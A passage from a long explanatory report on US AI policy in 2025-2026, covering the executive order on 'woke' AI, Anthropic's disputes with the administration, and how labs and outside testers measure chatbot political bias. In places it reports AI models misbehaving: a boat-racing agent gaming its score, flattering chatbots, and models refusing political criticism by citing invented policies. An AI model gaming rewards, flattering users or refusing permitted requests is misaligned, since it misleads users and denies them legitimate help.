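The change fits poorly with OpenAI's earlier reasoning. In February 2023 the company had written that labs might need outside review before training new systems as they got closer to AGI. By May 2025 Altman thought AGI was at most a few years away, and he was asking for less oversight. He could reply that the race with China had become closer. He told Cruz that American models led China's, but not by "a huge amount of time". A slow approval process might let China catch up. A less flattering explanation in Mowshowitz's post is that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". Both explanations are probably partly true, because the argument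 about China was also the one most likely to please the committee's chairman.

Altman's most specific warning that day was about ChatGPT's users. Senator Bernie Moreno asked him about children, and Altman himself raised the wider point that people were relying on AI for emotional support. "I think we have to understand it and watch it very carefully," he said. OpenAI had begun withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o ten days earlier.

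### The order on "woke" AI

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, only if their developers follow two principles.

"Truth-seeking" requires models to "be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or conflicting. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

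The word "intentionally" matters because a slant that a model picks up from its training text or raters, as ChatGPT may have done, would be hard to call intentional. The last condition also lets companies comply by publishing the instructions and specifications that shape a model's answers, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, instead of proving that the answers have no slant.

Trump's order cites examples much like those that had circulated online since ChatGPT's release. In one, an unnamed model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, which sounds like Gemini's 2024 images. The order also cites another model's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI", using a word that AI safety researchers had applied to human extinction.

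DEI is also the only dogma the order names, so a company might reasonably conclude that the administration cared more about a left-wing slant than a right-wing one. The two principles can also conflict. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as DEI concepts, but social scientists study both, and a model that puts scientific inquiry first would have to report their findings.

Trump gave his budget office 120 days to write the detailed instructions, and it took about three weeks longer. On 11 December its director, Russell Vought, issued memo M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated the definition of neutrality but left out the reference to DEI. He told agencies to ask every vendor for four things:

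- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the model's training, risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox

An agency can ask for more if its plans for the model require it. Examples include bias test results, a description of the content filters, or a list of changes made to satisfy "any regulation from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". Read literally, that phrase covers California as well as the European Union. Vought told agencies that, where practicable, they should avoid demanding secrets such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

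Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to rewrite their purchasing policies. They must put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones before extending them. The memo does not apply to national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow it there too. It also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork, and agencies need not apply the contract terms to free open-source models. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

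A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it does not, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) includes a clause for purchasing staff to insert in contracts where AI is a main part of what they are buying. The department sent them the guidance on 8 May 2026, two months after Vought's deadline. Under the clause, a model must "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This is a stricter test than Trump's, because a model with a systematic slant would fail it even if nobody intended the slant.

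The contractor must test for bias, including with pairs of matching prompts from opposite political sides. It must also check that the model still complies at least once a year, unless the government sets a different schedule, and correct any serious bias at its own expense. If it fails to correct the bias in time, the Department of Energy can withhold payment, switch off some of the AI's functions, record the failure so that it counts against the company in future bids, or end the contract. The same terms apply to subcontractors.

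The clause also requires tests for "demographic" bias, which is close to what OpenAI meant by bias in 2020. A policy against "woke" AI therefore still covers the older concern about unfair treatment of social groups. But the department has not yet applied the rule to its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

### What the labs were free to say

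None of these rules governed what a lab said about AGI. Companies that sold to the government had to hand over documents and accept the contract terms, but they could still warn about extinction. Other companies had no new duties. In the order, Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. At the signing he went further and urged, but did not require, all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

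The leading labs probably had to do little extra to complete the required paperwork, because they already published usage policies and reports on their models. The optional bias tests and the Energy Department's clause are more demanding.

Some of the labs' new language also predates the order, which is evidence against the order having caused it. OpenAI published its principle that no idea is inherently off limits in the same week as Vance's speech, five months before the order. Two months before the order, Altman told the Senate that prior approval would be disastrous. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* responded to the administration's plan, which was released on the same day as the order. It praised the plan's support for infrastructure and safety testing, but also called for strict export controls and standards for transparency in AI development, which it said were crucial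 for "securing American AI leadership". A year or two earlier, the company might have argued for transparency mainly as a protection against catastrophe.

The labs made these choices while dealing with a government that could help or hurt them in many ways. Anthropic offered Claude across the federal government for $1, presumably because it wanted the government to come to depend on its product. A lab in that position has good reason to choose arguments that officials like, even if no rule requires it.

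### Clark, Sacks and Amodei

In October 2025, by contrast, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published in *Import AI 431* a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" (Clark, 2025). He compared people in 2025 to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

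He gave several reasons for being afraid. Anthropic's latest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed many more signs of situational awareness, meaning that it sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was an AI tool. AI was also starting to write parts of the software that labs used to build its successors. And he recalled a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game, which he and Amodei had written about there in 2016. Instead of finishing the race, it kept circling back to the same target, crashing and catching fire each time, because that scored more points.

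Clark thought a chatbot that learns to seem helpful has the same problem as the boat. He has a friend with manic episodes who sometimes announces that he will sell everything and start a new life. Clark tells him to sleep on it, but a modern chatbot might tell the friend that he is absolutely right. Clark treats flattery as a small case of the alignment problem, as OpenAI did in its account of the GPT-4o update.

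Clark wanted the public to force labs to publish data on jobs, mental health, child safety and misaligned systems. He also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He was arguing that transparency rules should be ready before a crisis, but a suspicious reader could take the remark as a plan to use fear to win regulation.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, read the essay in roughly that way. On 14 October he replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means a company getting a regulator to serve its interests, for example with rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation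 that he said was hurting start-ups.

Others quickly joined the dispute. In *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, Nolan (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said had traditionally been allied with the left. He saw concern about AGI as itself partisan. Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys", while Musk sided with Sacks. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use.

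Anthropic had given the administration reasons to be annoyed. It had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and was the only major lab to support SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Amodei had also compared Trump to a "feudal warlord".

In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) answered Sacks on 21 October without naming him. He agreed with Vance that people should get as much good and as little harm from AI as possible. He listed Anthropic's federal contracts under the heading "Our alignment with the Trump administration on key areas of AI policy", where "alignment" meant agreement with the White House.

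He did not change his position on regulation. He wrote that the Senate had rejected the ban on state laws by 99 votes to 1, and that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but could not wait for Congress. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it does not fully answer the charge of regulatory capture, because a law that requires a company to do what it already does costs that company little and may cost a large, less careful rival more.

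Sacks had also accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei replied that the data contradicted the claim that Anthropic's models were uniquely biased. He cited a January study from the Manhattan Institute that found Claude less biased than most of its main competitors. The institute is a conservative think tank that had also published Rozado's work on ChatGPT. Amodei also cited a Stanford study of how users perceived different models. He described political neutrality as one of Anthropic's goals, though the company's 2023 statement of views had not mentioned it.

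Amodei then conceded that no model is balanced in every reply, because developers "are never fully in control of their outputs". He meant this as a defence of Anthropic's neutrality against critics who pick out embarrassing answers. Clark's fear is based on the same lack of control, since a lab that cannot fully control what its model says about taxes may have trouble controlling what a far more capable model does.

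He did not press the second half of that argument. He promised to speak honestly about risks and wrote that Anthropic would not take some risks for money, but he did not mention catastrophe or loss of control. The most serious danger he described was that American chips would help China win the race. Eight days after Clark published his essay about the creature in the dark, Anthropic was emphasizing concerns that Washington was much more comfortable with, though its policies had not changed.

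That pattern continued for the rest of the year. On 2 December Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee. His testimony, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), still described the company's purpose as building "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI, nearly the words of its first funding announcement in 2021. Two days later Amodei met administration officials to repair relations. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that one area of agreement was the importance of "America and its democratic allies winning the AI race".

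### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The repair did not last. In January 2026 Amodei said that letting China buy advanced Nvidia chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The journalist Derek Thompson later raised this remark in an interview with Clark, asking why the government should let private companies build AI at all if it was so much like a nuclear weapon. Clark answered that AI was more like a factory that makes both cars and nuclear weapons, and that society had to work out how to govern such factories.

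Anthropic and the Pentagon soon disagreed over how the military could use Claude. In October 2025, Amodei had cited a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, as proof that Anthropic cooperated with the government. By early 2026, the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons.

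In late February he publicly refused to drop the exceptions. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who ran the department, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

Giving in would have been much easier for Anthropic, so the dispute is strong evidence that labs don't simply say and do whatever the government wants. It is weaker evidence about AGI safety, because the two exceptions concerned what a customer could do with an existing model, and Anthropic's argument about unreliable weapons was closer to product safety than to fear of a superintelligence. In the same week, Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the old promise to pause, a commitment about future models that the company had dropped because of competition.

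OpenAI got on better with the administration. In July 2026 Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with Lutnick and other officials before releasing GPT-5.6 to the general public, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). He did not say what they were. On 2 September, a few weeks before the labs signed a White House accord on AI, Lutnick interviewed him at a G20 ministers' meeting in North Carolina. Altman called the government's review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process", Axios reported in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

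Altman was now praising a government review of a model before its release, in a conversation with the official who had removed "safety" from the American institute's name. The review was voluntary, so he had not gone back to asking for licences.

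## How do labs measure political neutrality, and what do the scores show?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published results of bias tests in autumn 2025. From that December, federal agencies could ask companies that sold them AI for such results. Altman had promised in February 2023 to make ChatGPT more neutral, and OpenAI took more than two and a half years to publish measurements of its neutrality.

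OpenAI measured slant in a model's answers to political questions. Anthropic measured what it calls even-handedness, or whether a model helps people on opposite sides equally well. A model that writes excellent essays both for and against abortion rights could pass Anthropic's test but still do badly on OpenAI's if it volunteers its own opinion of abortion.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The topics come partly from the platforms of the main American parties and partly from cultural disputes, such as those over parenting. Each topic has one neutral question, a mildly worded one from each political side, and an angrily worded one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.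 The angry liberal question mentions "racist border militarization", and the angry conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

OpenAI then studied its models' answers and sorted the bias it found into five kinds:

- dismissing the user's view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- escalating, which means taking up the user's political stance and amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
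- covering one side more fully when several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for only one
- refusing a political question without a good reason under the Model Spec

GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI wrote reference answers to show what objectivity should look like and used them to check and refine the grading. The angry conservative question goes on to ask why America does not use its military to make the border safer. A model would be escalating if it agreed that an invasion was under way, dismissing the user if it put "invaded" in scare quotes, and covering one side if it gave only the arguments against sending troops.

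Among OpenAI's older models, o3 had a worst-case score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These scores are useful for comparing OpenAI's models with each other, but it is hard to say how biased a model with a score of 0.107 is when even the reference answers did not score zero.

The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on angry ones, and they were least objective on angry liberal questions. They rarely refused to answer, although refusals had been a common complaint in 2023. Their usual faults were giving opinions as their own, covering one side more fully and amplifying the user's anger. Amplifying anger is close to flattery, so some of what OpenAI measured as political bias may be the same fault that led it to withdraw the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

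OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. That could still be up to a million responses a week. This figure uses the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in the spring and assumes each got 20 answers a week, for a total of 10 billion.

The percentage is also low because most answers, such as recipes, have nothing to do with politics and count as unbiased. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share was similar, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than 0.2% of political answers were biased (0.01% divided by 5.75%), which is far lower than outside testers have found. The estimate also depends heavily on the score above which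 OpenAI counted an answer as biased, because even its own reference answers scored above zero. OpenAI did not give that score.

### Anthropic's matched pairs

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported results from a different test, which used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as for a persuasive essay, a funny story or an evaluation of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing perspectives, and refusals.

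One pair of prompts concerns the healthcare policies of Democrats and Republicans. Suppose a user asks for an essay in favour of the Democrats' policy, and the model writes three detailed paragraphs. In a separate chat, another user asks for the same essay about the Republicans' policy and gets a few bullet points. The model would score badly for even-handedness, even if every bullet point was true. It would score well if it wrote three equally good paragraphs each time. If it also conceded in each essay that the other party's plan has some merit, it would score on opposing perspectives too. If it declined to write the Republican essay, the grader would record a refusal.

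Anthropic compared two of its own models with four from other companies. Some of the six models ran with a system prompt, which is the instructions a model receives before each conversation.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Anthropic's |
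| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Meta's |

Anthropic uses its system prompt to tell Claude to be balanced on political questions, and found that such instructions can make a noticeable difference. GPT-5 and Gemini were tested without them. GPT-5's 89% may therefore understate how balanced ChatGPT is for its users, although Gemini scored highest under the same condition.

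On the other measures, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies, more than any other model. A higher figure is not obviously better, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments in it. Llama 4 refused most often, in 9% of cases, while Grok hardly ever refused.

Llama 4's results are surprising because Meta had advertised the model's neutrality. At its launch in April 2025, Meta said that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and that it gave strongly slanted answers about as often as Grok. In Anthropic's evaluation, Llama 4 scored 30 points lower than Grok. Both companies could be right, since they used different prompts and counted different faults. For example, a model could write a strong essay for one party and a weak one for the other without refusing either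 request or slanting either essay more than the user asked.

### What a three-point lead is worth

Anthropic rightly regarded the top four models as about equally even-handed. With 1,350 pairs, sampling error would move a score near 95% by only about a point either way. The choice of grader adds more uncertainty. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same material, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time. The 8% disagreement is larger than the three-point gap between Gemini's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores. Anthropic found only 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders.

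Even 92% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them, both passing 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both failing 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

Disagreements about individual pairs can cancel out in an average, so Anthropic also compared the models' overall scores under different graders. The even-handedness scores given by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86. With so few models, however, one very low score can produce most of a correlation that high, even if the graders disagree about the order of the other models.

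Llama 4 also produced the biggest disagreement between the graders. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one of the replies said only that the issue was complex and people had different perspectives. Claude failed such pairs because the tested model had not done what the user asked. Claude's grading seems closer to the purpose of the test. But a company that wants to look neutral can get a better score by using a lenient grader, and no outside body decides which grader is correct.

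Two graders can also agree because they share a slant. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of political values in longer role-played exchanges, used three judges with different leanings: a Grok model, a GPT model and a Claude model. The judges agreed closely, but they did not place a deliberately balanced answer exactly in the centre, and they penalised right-leaning answers strongly. Checking Claude's grades against GPT-5's therefore protects against favouritism towards Claude, but may not reveal a bias common to both.

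An obvious objection to these scores is that the labs test their own models. Anthropic answered this objection better than OpenAI. It published its prompts and grading instructions so that anyone could repeat the test, and it reported that two rivals had scored slightly higher than its own models. OpenAI explained its method in detail but published only a shortened version of the grader's instructions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) named three outside organisations that were reviewing how its models handle free expression, including political conversations: The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project.

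### From 95% to 99%

Anthropic worked on neutrality before it publicised the work. It says it has trained Claude since early 2024 on traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal, and has reported on political bias for each new model since February 2025. Both practices began before Trump's order on "woke" AI. But the November post came about three weeks after Amodei defended Claude against Sacks's accusations, and Fortune (2025) linked it to the administration's campaign. Politics probably affected when Anthropic advertised its neutrality more than whether the company cared about it.

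Some of this training may also work against the effort to reduce flattery. In one of the traits Anthropic published, Claude states that it is not its place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". That is sensible when a chatbot is discussing abortion, but applied too broadly, it could make a model reluctant to tell people they are mistaken.

Anthropic's even-handedness scores changed little for months. In April 2026, it reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its October post on the midterm elections, it reported 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a website run largely by machines. The site checked five of Anthropic's pages and could not find how many prompt pairs the company had used for the October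 scores or which model had graded them.

The site also ran a small test with graders from outside Anthropic. They judged Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could be 99%, but it could also be in the eighties. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did worse on repeated trials of one email request, refusing the Republican version seven times out of ten and the Democratic version once. If Anthropic's models really do score 99%, the company will need a harder test, because the current one can show almost no further improvement.

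By 2026, Anthropic routinely included neutrality in its safety reporting. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions a slight improvement in even-handedness in the same summary as its findings on biological weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment.

In the October post, Anthropic also reports how people use Claude for politics, based on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations were specifically about elections or voting, and people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. People mostly wanted information, such as how to register. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. A slanted answer could matter most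 there, because voters tend to know little about those contests and have few other sources.

Anthropic also tested whether people could misuse Claude in elections, which had been OpenAI's main political worry in 2021. The test used 300 harmful requests, such as for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. In longer simulated attempts to manipulate public opinion, it responded appropriately 94% of the time. Even-handedness doesn't help a model distinguish between requests from real campaigns, which it should help, and requests from fake ones, which it should refuse but which may look much the same.

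### Outside tests found more slant

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published by the Washington Post in June 2026, reported a much less flattering result. Schaul asked six models more than two dozen political questions, told them to answer in no more than 30 words, and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. For example, it endorsed abolishing the electoral college and introducing single-payer healthcare.

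The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on "conservative principles", leaned left twelve times as often as right.

Claude's 43% can be consistent with even-handedness scores of about 95% because most of Anthropic's prompts specify which side to argue, while the Post's questions leave the choice to the model. A model can argue both sides well and still favour one when it has to choose. Anthropic's measure is more relevant if people mostly ask Claude to draft or explain arguments, and the Post's is better if they mostly ask what they should think about a Supreme Court case.

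OpenAI said it could not replicate the results, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers that Schaul got from Gemini. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect normal use, because Claude usually has more space to give context. The 30-word limit did leave little space to cover a debate such as taxation, and Schaul used the companies' APIs with his own instructions instead of their chatbot apps. But Gemini nearly always fitted both sides into 30 words, so the limit cannot fully explain why GPT-5.5 did not.

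OpenAI's test should also have been able to detect this fault, because the five kinds of bias it measures include one-sided coverage and giving opinions. Yet OpenAI estimates that hardly any real answers are biased, which is far from 80%. The models were different, and ChatGPT's standing instructions may account for part of the gap. Running OpenAI's 500 questions and the Post's on the same model, with the same instructions, would show how much of the gap these differences explain.

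In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI replied that a test through its developer interface did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Few people would see such answers, because voters rarely ask a chatbot whom to vote for and even more rarely forbid it to discuss the alternatives.

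Grok leaned left in the Post's test but heavily Republican in Convovo's. One possible reason is that it looked up the candidates online. Its search results included posts from X in 41% of answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. A model can pick up a left-leaning slant from its training text and still give right-leaning answers if it draws mostly on conservative sources. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems find and select the sources, so its score does not cover this kind of slant.

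Small changes to a test can also move a model's apparent politics. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) gave the Political Compass quiz to eight openly available models in 300 different ways, varying features such as the instructions, language and answer format. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but these choices shifted their positions considerably. OpenAI had rejected the same quiz because multiple-choice questions do not resemble normal use. Chatterjee's results support that decision and weaken any claim that one number can describe a model's politics.

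### Equal treatment and accuracy

A model can treat both sides equally and still be wrong. Suppose one user asks a model for the evidence for a link between vaccines and autism, and another asks for the evidence against one. An accurate model would give the second user much stronger evidence, and a grader who looked for equal strength might mark it down. A model that invented studies to balance the two answers could score higher. Anthropic includes accuracy among its aims for Claude, but its even-handedness score does not measure accuracy.

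OpenAI tried to avoid the problem in its definitions. It counts one-sided coverage as bias only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints, and it allows a model to correct a user's facts. This rule is reasonable, but somebody must decide which viewpoints are legitimate, and in OpenAI's test the company's staff did so when they wrote the reference answers.

The Decoder raised the same objection to the Post's figures, arguing that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Gemini's balance, for example, made it the only model to offer an argument in favour when Schaul asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom Schaul interviewed, said neutrality was "only one of the values that we actually care about", and she worried more about harm to vulnerable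 people.

Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on the study that supplied the Post's questions, thought that most political questions lack a known true answer, because answering them takes values as well as facts. His team had asked 10,000 Americans to judge AI answers, and the respondents preferred neutral ones even to answers that favoured their own party. So a lab has a commercial reason to aim for balance, whatever the government wants. Some academics go further than Budak, and the *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* mentions the view that neutrality is an ill-posed and possibly harmful goal.

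Factual errors may be a bigger problem for voters than slant, and a test of even-handedness can miss them if a chatbot gives Democrats and Republicans the same wrong answer. In May 2026 the company Forum AI published a study in which researchers put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported a rate of nearly 52% for Grok. The study also found that 90% of election answers failed, but this figure is less informative because an answer could fail on accuracy, bias or its choice of sources.

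### Outside the United States

Anthropic acknowledged that it had concentrated on American politics. OpenAI also started with American English, though it reported early signs that the same kinds of bias appear in other regions. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) tested for political bias much more widely, with 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote passages for a position, passages against it and passages meant to be neutral. A statistical classifier then estimated where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

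That midpoint moved with the language, so a model might be close to the middle on democracy in one language and noticeably nearer one side in another. Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, so users who switched chatbots but kept the same language would gain little. How the researchers worded their requests accounted for 88% of the variation. They also used a single set of translations, so they could not fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of particular words.

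Amayuelas and colleagues also used Anthropic's grading method on more than 12,000 pairs. Their chosen grader, a Gemini model, judged 14.5% of them uneven. When they tried graders from other developers, the share of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. This spread on the same replies is larger than the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 in Anthropic's table. But the graders agreed that all 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change. When the models were uneven, they far more often gave better help to the side in favour, which on climate change was the side that supported environmental policies.

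Some political bias is unrelated to left and right. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 14% of requests about countries with broad freedom of speech and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. Suzor's *An Export We Don’t Want* lists the restrictive countries as Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and the others as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

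The researchers sent their requests from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, so no local law required these refusals. Gemini 3 Pro still refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Other models refused on the grounds of a supposed policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote the same sort of flyer about Trump or King Charles.

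Training meant to prevent harm may partly explain why the models are more useful to critics of democratic governments than to critics of autocratic ones. Claude Opus 4 explained one refusal by saying that protest material could put people at risk, and models that advised against protesting in restrictive countries often mentioned danger to the user. However, the Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. The Board used only a few prompts and could not tell whether the cause was training text, safety training or deliberate restrictions. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reported that the Associated Press asked several AI companies to respond and got no immediate replies.

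A test that compares only Democrats with Republicans would miss all of this. It would also miss the disparities found in *Poli-Bias* (2026), which gave models legally equivalent disputes and changed the countries involved. The models analysed the same conduct differently depending on which country was responsible.

### Longer conversations and memory

Anthropic also acknowledged that its main test covers one short prompt and one reply. Real users argue back, and a chatbot may remember earlier conversations with them. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that most of the seven chatbots it tested had guardrails against taking political positions, but that these were easy to get around. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4 were the exceptions.

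In the last days before the 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers tested how memory affects ChatGPT's answers about the election. They had 160 users in five states ask the same questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without being told which were personalised. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that the answers moved towards the user's own party when memory was on. ChatGPT told users how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the shift seemed to be in what the answers emphasised.

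The effect was very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the results are preliminary. But a neutrality score for ChatGPT's default behaviour would not include it, because the slant depends on who is asking. OpenAI warned in 2023 that taking customisation too far could have this effect.

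## Why did lab leaders return to warnings of catastrophe in 2026?

While Anthropic and OpenAI were testing their models for political slant, their chief executives went back to warning about catastrophe. In October 2025 Amodei had answered Sacks's accusation of fear-mongering without mentioning loss of control. Three months later he published an essay of nearly 20,000 words on what could go wrong with powerful AI. By September 2026 he and Altman were saying that labs might have to slow down.

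### Amodei's essays of January and June

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei wrote, "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power." He described dangers including bioterrorism, dictatorship, upheaval in the job market and extreme concentration of wealth. He also counted AI companies among the risks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) reported that he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

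Amodei wanted his warning to sound different from earlier ones. He thought "doomerism" had peaked between 2023 and 2024 and had often relied on exaggerated language, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026).

He also still opposed slowing down. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop. Critics could therefore accuse him of describing a terrible danger while continuing to build it, and Quartz described his warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

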